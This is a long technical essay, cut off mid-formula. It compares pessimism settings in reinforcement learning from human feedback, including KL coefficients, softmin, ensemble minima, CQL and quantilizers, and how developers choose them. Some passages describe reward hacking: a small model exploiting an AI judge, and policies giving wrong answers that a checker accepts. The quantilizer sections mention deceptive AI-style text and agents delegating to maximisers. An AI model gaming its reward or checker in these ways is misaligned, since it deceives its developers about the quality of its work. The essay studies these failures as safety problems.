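Yu and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need delicate tuning, which is true for λ between 0.6 and 1, but at 0.2 the penalty did little. Their formula subtracts λ times the error from the full reward, yet their table describes λ = 1 as using the penalty alone, which makes λ the penalty's share of the total weight. On that reading, the best setting of 0.8 gives the penalty four times the weight of the reward, but putting 0.8 into the formula would give a much weaker penalty. Yu and colleagues expect the best value to be higher where the reward model is less reliable, so λ has to be chosen again for each task.

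### Many variants of one bad plan

A capable system cannot fill a quantilizer's top fraction with a harmful plan just by thinking of thousands of slightly different versions of it, though this is a common worry. The top fraction is a share of probability, so the versions split the plan's probability between them, and the bound applies to all of them together. If they make up a millionth of D in total, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one of them at most once in 10,000 decisions. The worry is justified if the designer gives every listed action equal weight, or lets an optimiser write the list, because then D is no longer the distribution that the designer had reason to trust.

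Another suggestion is to skip the highest-ranked actions and sample, for example, between the 85th and 95th percentiles. This also makes actions up to ten times as likely, so the guarantee on hidden cost is the same as for sampling from the top 10 per cent, but the proxy reward is lower. It helps only if the designer has reason to think the harm is concentrated in the highest-ranked actions.

### Repeated decisions

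The bound applies to a single decision. If a system makes a million decisions with q = 0.01, it may cause 100 disasters where the trusted person would have caused one. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each decision, it is still at most 1/q times the person's.

Harm that depends on a combination of decisions can become much more likely, because the factors multiply. At q = 0.1, a sequence of ten choices can become ten billion times as likely as under D, even though each choice is only ten times as likely. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The same problem affects a version of best-of-n that selects a response block by block. Beirami and colleagues report that this version reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with an n about ten times smaller. But with n = 10 and five blocks, a complete response can become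 up to 100,000 times as likely.

The designer could apply the quantilizer once, to whole plans. This restores the bound but leaves little room for improvement, since a single q of 0.01 then applies to all the choices in the plan together. The designer could instead limit how much more often the system reaches each situation than the trusted person would, much as Laidlaw and colleagues compared situations as well as actions in their insulin simulation.

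### A trusted distribution that isn't safe

*Embedded Agency* also asks where trusted distributions come from. The natural answer today is a language model trained on human writing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, considers asking such a model how a good person would carry out a task. The model might write as someone who believes they are good but isn't. Asking for an extremely capable person makes the answers more useful but also raises the chance of a harmful one, and sampling many times might even produce text in the style of a deceptive AI pretending to be human. The model also gives some probability to things that no trusted person would do, as Cohen and colleagues point out about imitators, and a quantilizer can multiply that probability by 1/q.

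Delegation is a similar case. An agent that accepts any sufficiently good action might build a maximiser to do its work, because doing so is an effective way to get good results. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the step is very unlikely under D, though this protection weakens as the step becomes more probable under D.

The essay's main objection is that the same factor limits good and bad outcomes. A single sample from a model of human behaviour is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve an open problem in quantum chemistry. If a solution has one chance in a billion under D, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10 million attempts. Making success likely would require a q of about one in a billion, which would make the bound on harm useless and require about a billion samples per answer.

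A commenter on the essay replies that quantilizers were never supposed to make generative models safer, only to be safer than other kinds of optimisation when D really is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The commenter also suggests saving computation by training a new model on the filtered outputs. That model could then serve as the next trusted distribution, but the factors would multiply again. Two rounds at q = 0.1 select the same top 1 per cent as one round at q = 0.01, and they can also raise the hidden harm a hundredfold.

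## Whether the five settings express the same pessimism

A quantilizer with q = 1 and a policy trained with a very large β both copy a trusted distribution, but this doesn't show that all five settings measure the same quantity on different scales. The table compares the settings.

| Setting | Error it guards against | No pessimism | Full pessimism | Unit | What the designer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
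| KL coefficient β | Wrong scores for responses that are rare under the reference policy | β = 0: the highest-scoring response | β very large: the reference policy | Reward per nat | The reference policy |
| Softmin temperature T | One bad component hidden by good ones | T very large: the mean | T near 0: the lowest score | Reward per nat | That the scores are comparable and the low ones are real |
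| Ensemble minimum, with n models | High scores that only some reward models give | n = 1: one model's score | n very large: the lowest score any model gives | A count | That the models make different errors |
| CQL coefficient α | Inflated value estimates for actions missing from the data | α = 0: ordinary Q-learning | α very large: imitation of the records | Reward | The recorded rewards |
| Quantilizer fraction q | Hidden harm in anything that departs from the trusted distribution | q near 0: the highest-ranked action | q = 1: the trusted distribution | None | The trusted distribution |

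At full strength, β, α and q all lead to imitation, but a low temperature or a large ensemble still lets the policy move any distance from the reference, as long as the lowest score stays high.

Taking the minimum of several reward models protects against different errors than limiting departures from the reference policy with β or q. Suppose the reference policy produces a string of gibberish once in a million responses, and five reward models all overrate it by the same amount. Taking their minimum leaves the string just as overrated, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns it at most once in 10,000 responses. Now suppose the reference policy flatters the user in half of its answers, and one of the five models gives flattery a lower score. Adjusting β or q can at most return the policy to flattering half the time. The minimum lowers the score of every flattering answer, so training can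 push the share well below half.

No fixed formula converts one parameter's value into another's either. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes no response more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, whatever the scores are. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the limit is about 148 times if the scores span 5 points and about 22,000 times if they span 10.

### Two kinds of caution in one number

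Hahami and colleagues propose setting the disagreement penalty λ to 1/(2β) by default, where β is the KL coefficient. Lowering β therefore constrains the policy less but makes training more pessimistic about the reward.

In the earlier example, the reference policy produces a suspicious answer 1 per cent of the time and ordinary answers score 0. The table shows the suspicious answer's share of responses after training if the reward models' scores for it follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The second column shows what that share would be if all the models agreed on 5.

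| β | Models agree | Models disagree, λ = 0.5 | Models disagree, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 11% | 4.3% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 60% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 80% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | practically 0 |

With a fixed λ, a lower β always gives the disputed answer a larger share. Under the tie, the share peaks at about 19 per cent near β = 0.8 and then falls to nothing. Training becomes bolder about answers on which the models agree and more timid about the others, so "a low β" no longer describes a cautious or an incautious policy. (With a real ensemble the softmin can't fall below the lowest score. If even that score is above 0, the disputed answer eventually takes over again.)

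There is a case for some link between λ and β. A policy that stays close to the reference mostly writes text on which the reward model is accurate, so it needs little further protection, and a freer policy needs more. This supports raising λ as β falls, but not the exact formula, which Hahami and colleagues chose for simplicity.

### The same objective as Bayesian inference

Brekelmans and colleagues derived the KL penalty from an adversary who tampers with rewards. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, reach the same optimal policy without assuming an adversary or any doubt about the reward. They treat the reference policy π₀ as a prior and exp(r/β) as evidence, so β sets the strength of the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which is the optimal policy under the KL penalty.

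If the reward is uncertain, the Bayesian version becomes optimistic. Hahami and colleagues introduce the event that a response is "optimal" and give it probability exp(r/β) when the reward is r, after shifting the scores so that the highest possible one is 0. When r is unknown, the event's probability is the average of exp(r/β) over the possible rewards. Using that average in Bayes' rule amounts to giving the response a reward of

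β log(mean of exp(r/β)),

which is the optimistic counterpart of the softmin, with β as its temperature.

Answer A from the first example, with scores of 2, 2 and −1, is worth 1.62 by this formula at β = 1, 1.00 by the mean and 0.00 by the softmin. Answer B is worth 0.5 by all three. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the trained policy gives A 75, 62 or 38 per cent of the time, respectively. All three trained policies maximise a KL-penalised reward with the same β, but they use different rules for turning an uncertain reward into one number, and β alone doesn't determine which rule is used.

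Researchers already know of this optimism and mostly regard it as a fault. The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains that exact inference makes an agent seek risk when outcomes are partly random. The agent works out which actions are likely given that things went well, so it assumes good luck. For example, a ticket that pays 10 with a chance of 1 in 100 and otherwise nothing has an average payout of 0.1, but the formula values it at 5.4 when β = 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the effect "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature". The tutorial removes the effect with variational inference, an approximate method.

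A language model writing text has no random environment, but uncertainty about the reward has the same effect, because the formula treats the reward model that gives the highest score as correct. Rejecting that assumption leads only to the mean, rather than the softmin. Pessimism needs a separate argument, such as that training tends to favor overrated responses.

### Other reasons for a KL penalty

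Korbak and colleagues would keep the penalty even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Without it, the best policy is to give the single highest-scoring response every time, and they don't want a language model that can produce only one text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early (2020) application of the method, gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

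A line of algebra separates the two purposes. Minus β times the KL divergence equals

β × entropy of the policy + β × average of log π₀ under the policy.

The first term rewards variety regardless of how accurate the reward model is. The second penalises text that the reference policy would rarely generate. The same β multiplies both, so you can't tell from its value which one the developer cared about.

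A third purpose is to stop a model from losing skills. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this for tasks where a program can check the answer, which leaves much less reason to doubt the reward. The ordinary penalty limits how much training can improve accuracy on these tasks. If the reference policy is right 10 per cent of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the optimal policy is right only 23 per cent of the time at β = 1, but 94 per cent at β = 0.2.

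The paper's method, CoKL, penalises only changes in the relative frequencies of different correct answers. In theory, for any β above zero, the best policy then always answers correctly and keeps the reference policy's mix of correct answers. So CoKL's KL coefficient doesn't express pessimism about the reward. According to the paper, some other methods drop the penalty to encourage exploration, so a β of zero doesn't necessarily mean confidence in the reward either.

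Researchers who do want pessimism are dissatisfied with the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues argue that KL penalties are too weak to pass a test from the theory of offline learning. To pass, a method should be able to compete with a good policy using only data that cover that policy well. A method without pessimism needs data covering every policy that training might consider, because one overrated region can mislead it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) argues that penalties on individual tokens restrict the policy too much. It instead penalises responses that look like outliers in the reward model's internal representation, and presents this as equivalent to a pessimistic objective. Both criticisms can be right, since a KL penalty discourages harmless changes of wording but still allows a rare exploit with a high enough score.

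### Training that seeks risk

Some developers reverse the sign on purpose. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, train on

(1/b) × log(mean of exp(b × r)),

where the mean runs over the policy's responses to one prompt. (They write β for b.) As b goes from minus infinity through zero to plus infinity, the formula moves from the lowest reward through the mean to the highest. Negative values give the softmin, with −b as the risk coefficient, and Jiang and colleagues use positive ones.

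The researchers worry that ordinary training makes a model repeat solutions it already favours. In a toy problem with 100 actions, they started a policy near an action worth 0.6 when the best was worth 1. The policy never moved off the worse action when trained on the mean, but it found the best one when trained with b of 4 or more. For mathematics problems, they settled on b = 2. Compared with standard training, this raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct by about 4 percentage points on average, and accuracy on a single attempt held steady or improved. At very large numbers of attempts, two of the five models still did worse than before any reinforcement learning.

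This is sensible when a program checks the answers, because an overrated answer is then a small danger compared with never finding the right one. The preferred attitude can also depend on how people will use the model. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) give an example in *RSPO* where policy A averages a reward of 6 and policy B averages 5. If the user draws two responses and keeps the better one, A still averages 6, but B averages 7.5 if each of its responses is equally likely to score 10 or 0. Choosing B here doesn't depend on any assumption about errors in the reward.

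Even the labels "risk-seeking" and "risk-averse" are unreliable, because researchers apply both to similar methods. In *CurveRL*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give more weight to prompts on which the model ranks low, and call this risk-seeking. They write that no such weighting is best in general, because the choice reflects the designer's attitude to risk. In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also put extra weight on hard problems, to encourage exploration, but call their objective risk-averse.

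The disagreement is partly about what varies, because the same objective can seek risk across attempts at one prompt and avoid it across prompts. Sun and colleagues discuss a family of objectives that, at its risk-seeking extreme, amounts to maximising the average logarithm of the success rate. For any one prompt, this family favours a policy that gambles on a rare success. Across prompts, the average logarithm is higher for success rates of 50 and 50 per cent than for rates of 10 and 90, so maximising it favours even results.

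### Whether anyone can check

In other work the sign depends on whether the system can gather new data. An agent that tries an overrated action and sees the result can correct its estimate, but an agent with a fixed dataset can't. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) adds variance/(2τ) to the expected reward, whereas the pessimistic approximation subtracts it. The method sets τ by optimisation instead of a search over settings. It picks the τ that gives the lowest optimistic estimate, assuming that every such estimate is at least the best achievable value. This minimises one part of a bound on regret, the gap between what the agent earns and what the best policy would have earned.

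*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) shows that, in an earlier version of the method, the same parameter is also the temperature of the agent's random exploration. Lowering it raises the bonus for uncertainty and makes the agent's choices less random. One parameter again controls two things, as with λ = 1/(2β), but here a regret guarantee supports the link.

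Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, put the choice of sign into a single formula for human feedback. They fit the reward model by minimising

prediction error − sign × α × value of the best policy under that reward model.

The sign is +1 if people will compare new responses during training, and −1 if the comparisons are fixed in advance. Two teams with equally unreliable reward models and the same α would therefore take opposite attitudes if only one of them could ask for more labels. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) combines both attitudes by adding a bonus for uncertain rewards while penalising departures from the reference policy.

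### What a chosen value reveals

A developer who sets β to 0.05 accepts each nat of departure from the reference policy only if it adds at least 0.05 points of reward. The developer may have chosen that value because of doubt about the reward, a wish for variety, fear of losing skills, or a good result in a test run, and the value alone doesn't show which. A developer motivated only by doubt would drop the penalty if the reward were perfect, but Korbak and colleagues would keep it. Changes in β can also be more informative than a single value. If a team lowers β each time its reward model improves, doubt was probably part of the reason for the penalty.

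Of the five settings, the quantilizer fraction q is the closest to a measure of belief, because designers set it by dividing the hidden cost they expect by the cost they will tolerate. But it too mixes belief with preference. A designer who expects a cost of $10 per decision and tolerates $1,000 would set q to 0.01, and so would one who expects $100 and tolerates $10,000.

### Worst-case regret

So far pessimism has meant protecting a policy's value in bad cases. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is the wrong target. If the true reward is low for every response, no policy could have done well, so guarding against that case has little point. They instead minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is how far the policy's value falls short of the best policy's under the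 same possible reward.

Suppose a reward model scores two responses 1 and 0, and an opponent may change the scores by a total of δ. For δ up to 1, a designer who maximises worst-case value and one who minimises worst-case regret both always give the first response. At δ = 2, maximising worst-case value means giving each response half the time, because the opponent will cut the score of whichever is more common. The reward model's ranking then has no influence. Minimising worst-case regret means giving the first response 75 per cent of the time, which limits the regret to 0.75. An even split could have a regret of 1.5, if the opponent raises the first score to 3. The first response's share under regret minimisation falls towards a half as δ grows, so δ is another pessimism setting that someone has to choose.

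In the experiments, the regret method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard algorithms. Protecting the worst-case value reached only 0.79, which is good evidence that a worst case can be too cautious to be useful. This result may not apply to ensembles, because the opponent here has the same budget for every response, whereas an ensemble's disagreement gives some indication of which scores are doubtful.

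The regret method adds a bonus to the reward, favouring high-scoring responses that the policy seldom gives. To someone reading the code, this would look like encouragement to explore, but Wang and colleagues derived it as a protection against errors in the reward.

### Several safeguards at once

Developers often combine these methods, and two safeguards can penalise the same doubt twice. Suppose the rare answer in the earlier example is a real discovery, worth the 5 points that the reward models give it on average. The models' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, so using the lowest of five models' scores lowers the answer's score by 1.16 on average. The models all give ordinary answers a score of 0.

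| Safeguards | Discovery's share of responses |
|---|---|
| Mean of five models, β = 1 | 60% |
| Minimum of five models, β = 1 | 32% |
| Mean of five models, β = 2 | 11% |
| Minimum of five models, β = 2 | 6% |

Unfamiliar text is far from the reference policy, and the models are likely to disagree about it, so the two penalties tend to apply to the same responses. A developer who sets each penalty as if it were the only protection will probably lose more discoveries than intended.

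A combination can still work if the developer chooses the values together. For example, Coste and colleagues used a cautious ensemble with a much smaller β than a single reward model needed.

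## How the values are chosen in practice

Developers rarely choose such settings together. In their work on the softmin, Montero and colleagues tried about a dozen values of the risk coefficient k but copied the KL coefficient β from earlier papers, using a different value in each of their two sets of experiments. Researchers have chosen k and λ by comparing test scores, fixed one value of α for a whole family of tasks, and calibrated n in best-of-n sampling, which corresponds to 1/q, against trusted scores. β has the longest public record because anyone who trains a language model with reinforcement learning has to set it, even if only to zero.

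### Coefficients in published work

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to GPT-2, reports that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used a β of 0.05 the following year. Three of its summarisers ended 14, 18 and 19 nats from the reference policy, so the penalty lowered their average reward by 0.7 to 0.95 points. Best-of-n sampling would need more than 3 million draws per prompt to move 14 nats.

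OpenAI researchers used a lower value, 0.02, for most runs in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They write that they generally chose β "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a range of KL divergence they considered reasonable, although they ran a sweep for the learning rate at each model size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, plots human ratings against β, with poor ratings at 0 and 2 and the best ratings at around 0.01 to 0.02. *REBEL* (2024) returned to 0.05 for summarising Reddit posts and used it for every reinforcement learning method it compared. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) settled on 0.02 and 0.03 after a "minimal" search, because the gold reward improved somewhat at those values.

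All of these projects used a learned reward model. Projects that trained on problems with checkable answers have used smaller coefficients, usually with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.04 for DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO in 2024, and 0.001 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It reports that most current recipes use 0, including DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero. *iGRPO* (Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2026) also uses 0. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) still uses 0.001, and *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) starts at 0.005 and lowers it to zero during training.

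| Work | Source of the reward | β | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Reward model | 0.05 | Ended 14 to 19 nats from the reference |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | Reward model | 0.02 | Also tried 0.01 and 0.03 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Reward model | 0.01–0.02 | Best values by human rating |
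| *REBEL* | Reward model | 0.05 | Same for all reinforcement learning methods |
| DeepSeekMath | Reward model | 0.04 | Value as given by Li and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mostly answer checks | 0.001 | Value as given by Li and colleagues |
| *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* | Reward model | 0.02, 0.03 | Brief search |
| DAPO, Dr. GRPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero | Answer checks | 0 | No KL penalty |
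| Han and colleagues | Answer checks and the model's own probabilities | 0.001 | Same for PPO and GRPO |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Answer checks | 0 | Compared four values |
| Kakkar and colleagues | Mostly checks of query results | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 | Fixed schedule |
| Montero and colleagues, tool calls | Programmed rules | 0.001 | From earlier papers |
| Montero and colleagues, medical questions | AI judge | 0.04 | From an earlier paper |

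### Why the numbers are hard to compare

β, like T, means little without the scale of the reward, so the fall from 0.05 to zero may not reflect a steady decline in pessimism. Suppose two reward models rank every response identically, but a typical gap between responses is 0.5 points under the first and 5 points under the second. At β = 0.05, an improvement of that size offsets the penalty for 10 nats of departure under the first model and 100 under the second.

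GRPO makes the comparison harder because it rescales the reward for each prompt, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In terms of the original reward, the penalty per nat is then β times that standard deviation. If half the responses are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, the standard deviation is 0.5 and a β of 0.04 amounts to a penalty of 0.02 points per nat. If only one response in 16 is correct, the penalty falls to about 0.01. It is therefore weakest on prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the same β amounts to 0.04 points per nat on every prompt.

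Training code also differs in how it estimates the KL divergence. *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a documentation page for the open-source training library verl, lists several estimators. The estimator k1 is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a token to the reference's. k2 is half the square of that logarithm, and k3 is ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference's probability divided by the policy's.

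| Token's probability before and after training | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, then 0.5 | 2.30 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| 0.5, then 0.05 | −2.30 | 2.65 | 6.70 |

Averaged over many tokens that the policy writes, k1 and k3 give the same KL divergence, while k2 agrees with them only for small departures from the reference. But estimators with equal averages can affect training differently. *REBEL* and most older work subtract the log ratio from the reward. For a one-token answer, the pull against it is then 2.3β when it has become ten times as likely and 6.9β when it has become a thousand times as likely. GRPO usually puts k3 directly in the loss. Hatamizadeh and colleagues show that the gradient of this version gives a pull of β × (1 − ρ), which is 0.9β at ten times and never exceeds β. On average, this is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the trained policy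 to the reference. A β of 0.04 can therefore produce two different penalties even when the rewards are identical.

### The move to zero

One argument for setting β to 0 is that the reward is easier to trust when answers can be checked. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions another, that the penalty is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the penalty also slows training and may not improve results, and that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo therefore dropped it when training with rule-based rewards.

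Memory and computing time also affect the choice of β. The KL penalty requires the reference policy's probabilities, and keeping a second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to compute them takes about 14 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format. According to Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, the software doesn't load a reference model at β = 0, its default, which saves memory and time.

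Even at β = 0, GRPO and PPO clip each update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one step. But the change is measured against the policy that wrote the latest batch of responses, so small changes can add up. At 20 per cent per update, a probability can rise a hundredfold in 26 updates.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues measured how the penalty affects mathematical accuracy. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.87 per cent at β = 0, 70.23 at 0.0001, 69.31 at 0.001 and 69.91 at 0.01. The scores show no steady trend and span less than a point, so the differences are probably noise. The team chose zero to reduce overhead.

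Kakkar and colleagues, at JPMorganChase, found a clearer benefit when they trained models to write database queries. They set β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and 0 after that. On a small version of Gemma 4, this schedule raised accuracy by 2.09 percentage points over β = 0 throughout, or about 32 of the 1,534 test questions. Without a penalty, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled, while the model trained with the schedule kept learning past step 100. The researchers justified the penalty as a way to preserve exploration, not as a response to doubt about the reward. Since they compared only these two configurations, the result supports an early penalty but doesn't show that lowering it later helped.

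### What accuracy can miss

Under the standard KL penalty, even a tiny β, unlike zero, requires the best policy to keep the reference policy's proportions among equally rewarded answers. Suppose a reference policy answers a question correctly 9 per cent of the time, gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts 1 per cent of the time, and gives answers that the checker rejects the other 90 per cent of the time. An accepted answer earns 1 point. At β = 0.04, or any smaller value above zero, the best policy gives accepted answers practically every time, and nine in ten of them are correct, the same proportion as among the reference policy's accepted answers. At β = 0, a policy that always gives the wrong but accepted answer earns the same reward as one that is always right.

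*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty as selecting one target from the many policies that earn full reward, but the selection can be weak. In the example, the best policy beats the policy that gives only wrong accepted answers by 0.09 points at β = 0.04 and by 0.002 points at β = 0.001. A real training run could stop long before such a small difference had much effect.

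Li and colleagues tested how the KL penalty affects the choice among equally rewarded outputs. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences, then rewarded them for choosing any token from the right class. Before the reward training, the models favored different tokens within a class depending on what came earlier in the sequence. With GRPO and a β of at least 0.04, they kept those preferences almost exactly. Without a penalty, they settled on one token per class, mostly regardless of the earlier sequence. The change occurred somewhere between a β of 0.003 and 0.02. DeepSeekMath's coefficient is above that range and DeepSeek-R1's is below it, although different rewards and ways of estimating KL divergence could move the threshold.

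When two Qwen3 language models were trained without a penalty, their existing preferences within a class became ten to twenty times stronger, measured in log-odds, instead of disappearing. With a penalty, the preferences first grew and then returned to their original strength. This took at most 1,000 steps at β = 0.3 or more, but up to 10,000 in a run at β = 0.04. A team that trains for a few hundred steps may therefore stop before reaching the policy that its β would eventually produce. The study used an artificial task with one choice per sequence, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect on natural tasks is unknown.

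The comparison by Hatamizadeh and colleagues shows that β hardly affected accuracy on mathematics, but it doesn't show whether β changed which correct answers the model gave or how it reached them. Average benchmark accuracy can't reveal such a change, because all the policies in question give answers that count as correct.

Keeping the reference policy's proportions isn't always safe either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training with imperfect checkers, notes that a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees a low rate of exploits only if the reference policy rarely produces them and the limit on movement is tight. Two accepted answers can also earn equal rewards without being equally correct, so a penalty that preserves their ratio may preserve a mistake.

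The case for β = 0 is weaker when another language model judges the answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment in which a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics with a judge three times its size. Although the judge could see the correct answers, the model learned to exploit it, and the true reward collapsed.

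### Defaults and inheritance

Many values are software defaults. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used training library, lists 0.0 as the default β for GRPO. It cites studies that found the KL term inessential and says leaving it out has become common practice. Those studies trained models on checkable answers, but the default is the same for any reward. Someone who replaces an answer checker with an AI judge and changes nothing else will train without a KL penalty.

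In verl, the KL loss is off by default, but the GRPO instructions include turning it on, with a default coefficient of 0.001. Two people running the same algorithm on the same data can therefore get different penalties without choosing either. Han and colleagues built their method on verl and used 0.001. They may have kept the default, though the matching value doesn't prove it.

*REBEL*'s 0.05 could have come from the earlier summarisation work in a similar way. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states that it took its PPO settings from TRL's defaults. It also varied the KL coefficient to plot how much reward each method gained for a given divergence. Such a curve is more useful than a single result because it shows how a different β would have affected both reward and divergence.

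Montero and colleagues used two very different values of β in one paper because they took each from earlier work. For tool calling they used 0.001, following the recipe of two earlier papers, GDPO and ToolRL, to make the comparison with existing methods rigorous. For medical questions they used 0.04, from Rubrics-as-Rewards, which also supplied the data and grading criteria. The medical task had both the larger penalty and the less reliable reward, since an AI judge graded its answers while programmed rules graded the tool calls. But they give the earlier setups, not the reliability of the rewards, as their reason for the values.

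Copying β makes sense in research because when every method uses the same value, a difference in scores is more likely to come from the methods themselves. But the shared value may not be a good one, and the methods could rank differently at another value. β also affects the choice of k. Montero and colleagues compared their softmin settings at β = 0.04, and since k and β both restrain training, the best k might be higher with a weaker KL penalty.

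### Sweeps and controllers

A sweep, which trains a model at each of several values of β and compares the results, at least tests β on the task at hand, but the best value depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. As β fell, overall performance dropped sharply with the smaller reward model. The larger one still worked at lower values and gave better results there. A team that upgrades its reward model but keeps its old β may therefore be more pessimistic than it needs to be.

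The best β also depends on the test. In the same experiments, a low β reduced scores on AlpacaEval 2 less than on some other benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 compares responses using GPT-4's preferences, which the reward models had also learned from. A test that shares the reward model's biases will make heavy optimisation look safer than it is. InstructGPT's human ratings were a better basis for choosing β in this respect, but they were much more expensive to collect.

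*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* takes another approach to the variation between random seeds. In some experiments, a controller adjusts β during training to reach a target KL divergence. It computes

error = (current KL divergence − target) / target,

limits the result to between −0.2 and 0.2, and raises β if the error is positive or lowers it if it is negative. The limit makes the adjustment gradual. If each update multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × error, for example, β can rise by at most 2 per cent per update and needs 35 updates to double.

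The developer now chooses a target distance instead of β, which makes runs easier to compare because the setting no longer depends on the reward's scale. The target still needs a justification. The controller also responds to how far the policy has moved regardless of the reason, so it raises β after a useful discovery just as it does after reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues were more worried about such controllers than about a fixed β.

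*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β separately for each training example. The formula for the KL optimum implies that averaging the trained and reference policies' log-probabilities approximates the policy at twice the β. Mixing the log-probabilities lets the method estimate the effect of a slightly higher or lower β without training another model.

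### Calibration on a trusted sample

If a developer can obtain trusted rewards for a few hundred prompts, the data can set the amount of trust in the proxy. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, do this for methods that choose among a model's responses without further training. In the simplest case, they make each response's probability proportional to

(reference probability)^a × exp(b × proxy reward).

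With a = 1, this is the optimal policy under a KL penalty, and b is 1/β. The method samples responses to the calibration prompts, records each response's proxy and trusted rewards, and adjusts a and b by gradient ascent to maximise the trusted reward. The weights then stay fixed.

The experiment used multiple-choice science questions with images, a 7-billion-parameter model and an artificial proxy whose accuracy could be controlled. Calibration used 200 questions, and testing used the other 4,041. On its own, the model answered 63.4 per cent of the test questions correctly. With a = 1 and b restricted to zero or more, the weight b fell to zero once the proxy's accuracy was 40 per cent or lower, about the rate for random guessing. A weight of zero corresponds to an infinite β, so calibration removed the useless proxy's influence. When negative weights were allowed, the method also learned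 to avoid the answers that a very bad proxy rated highly.

The same procedure can choose the weights for combining several models' scores. For school mathematics, the researchers scored each response by its average log-likelihood under four language models and fitted the weights on another 200 examples. When one of the weaker models wrote the responses, selecting by the weighted combination usually beat selecting by any single model or by an unweighted sum. When the strongest model wrote them, all the methods performed about equally well.

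Calibrating the parameter on a sample comes closer than using a default value to measuring how far the reward can be trusted. But, as with HedgeTune, a small sample is likely to miss rare errors. The calibration also covers only the kinds of prompts and responses in the sample, so the developer has to repeat it when either changes.

### Choosing a value by what data could detect

Hansen and Sargent had a similar problem choosing θ, their counterpart of the softmin temperature T. They set it according to how easily data could distinguish the feared model from the trusted one. If a modest amount of data would show that the feared model is wrong, there is little reason to guard against it. Their measure is the detection-error probability, the chance that a statistical test picks the wrong model, averaged over the cases where each model is true. It is 50 per cent if the data can't separate the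 models and approaches zero as the data become decisive.

For a reward model, suppose a developer suspects that long answers get scores that are too high. People carefully grade n long answers. The reward model's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the trusted model is a bell curve centred on zero. An opponent who pays T per nat would shift that curve by 1/T points, which means that long answers are really worse than their scores by that amount on average. The best test based on n grades then has an error probability of

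Φ(−√n/(2T)),

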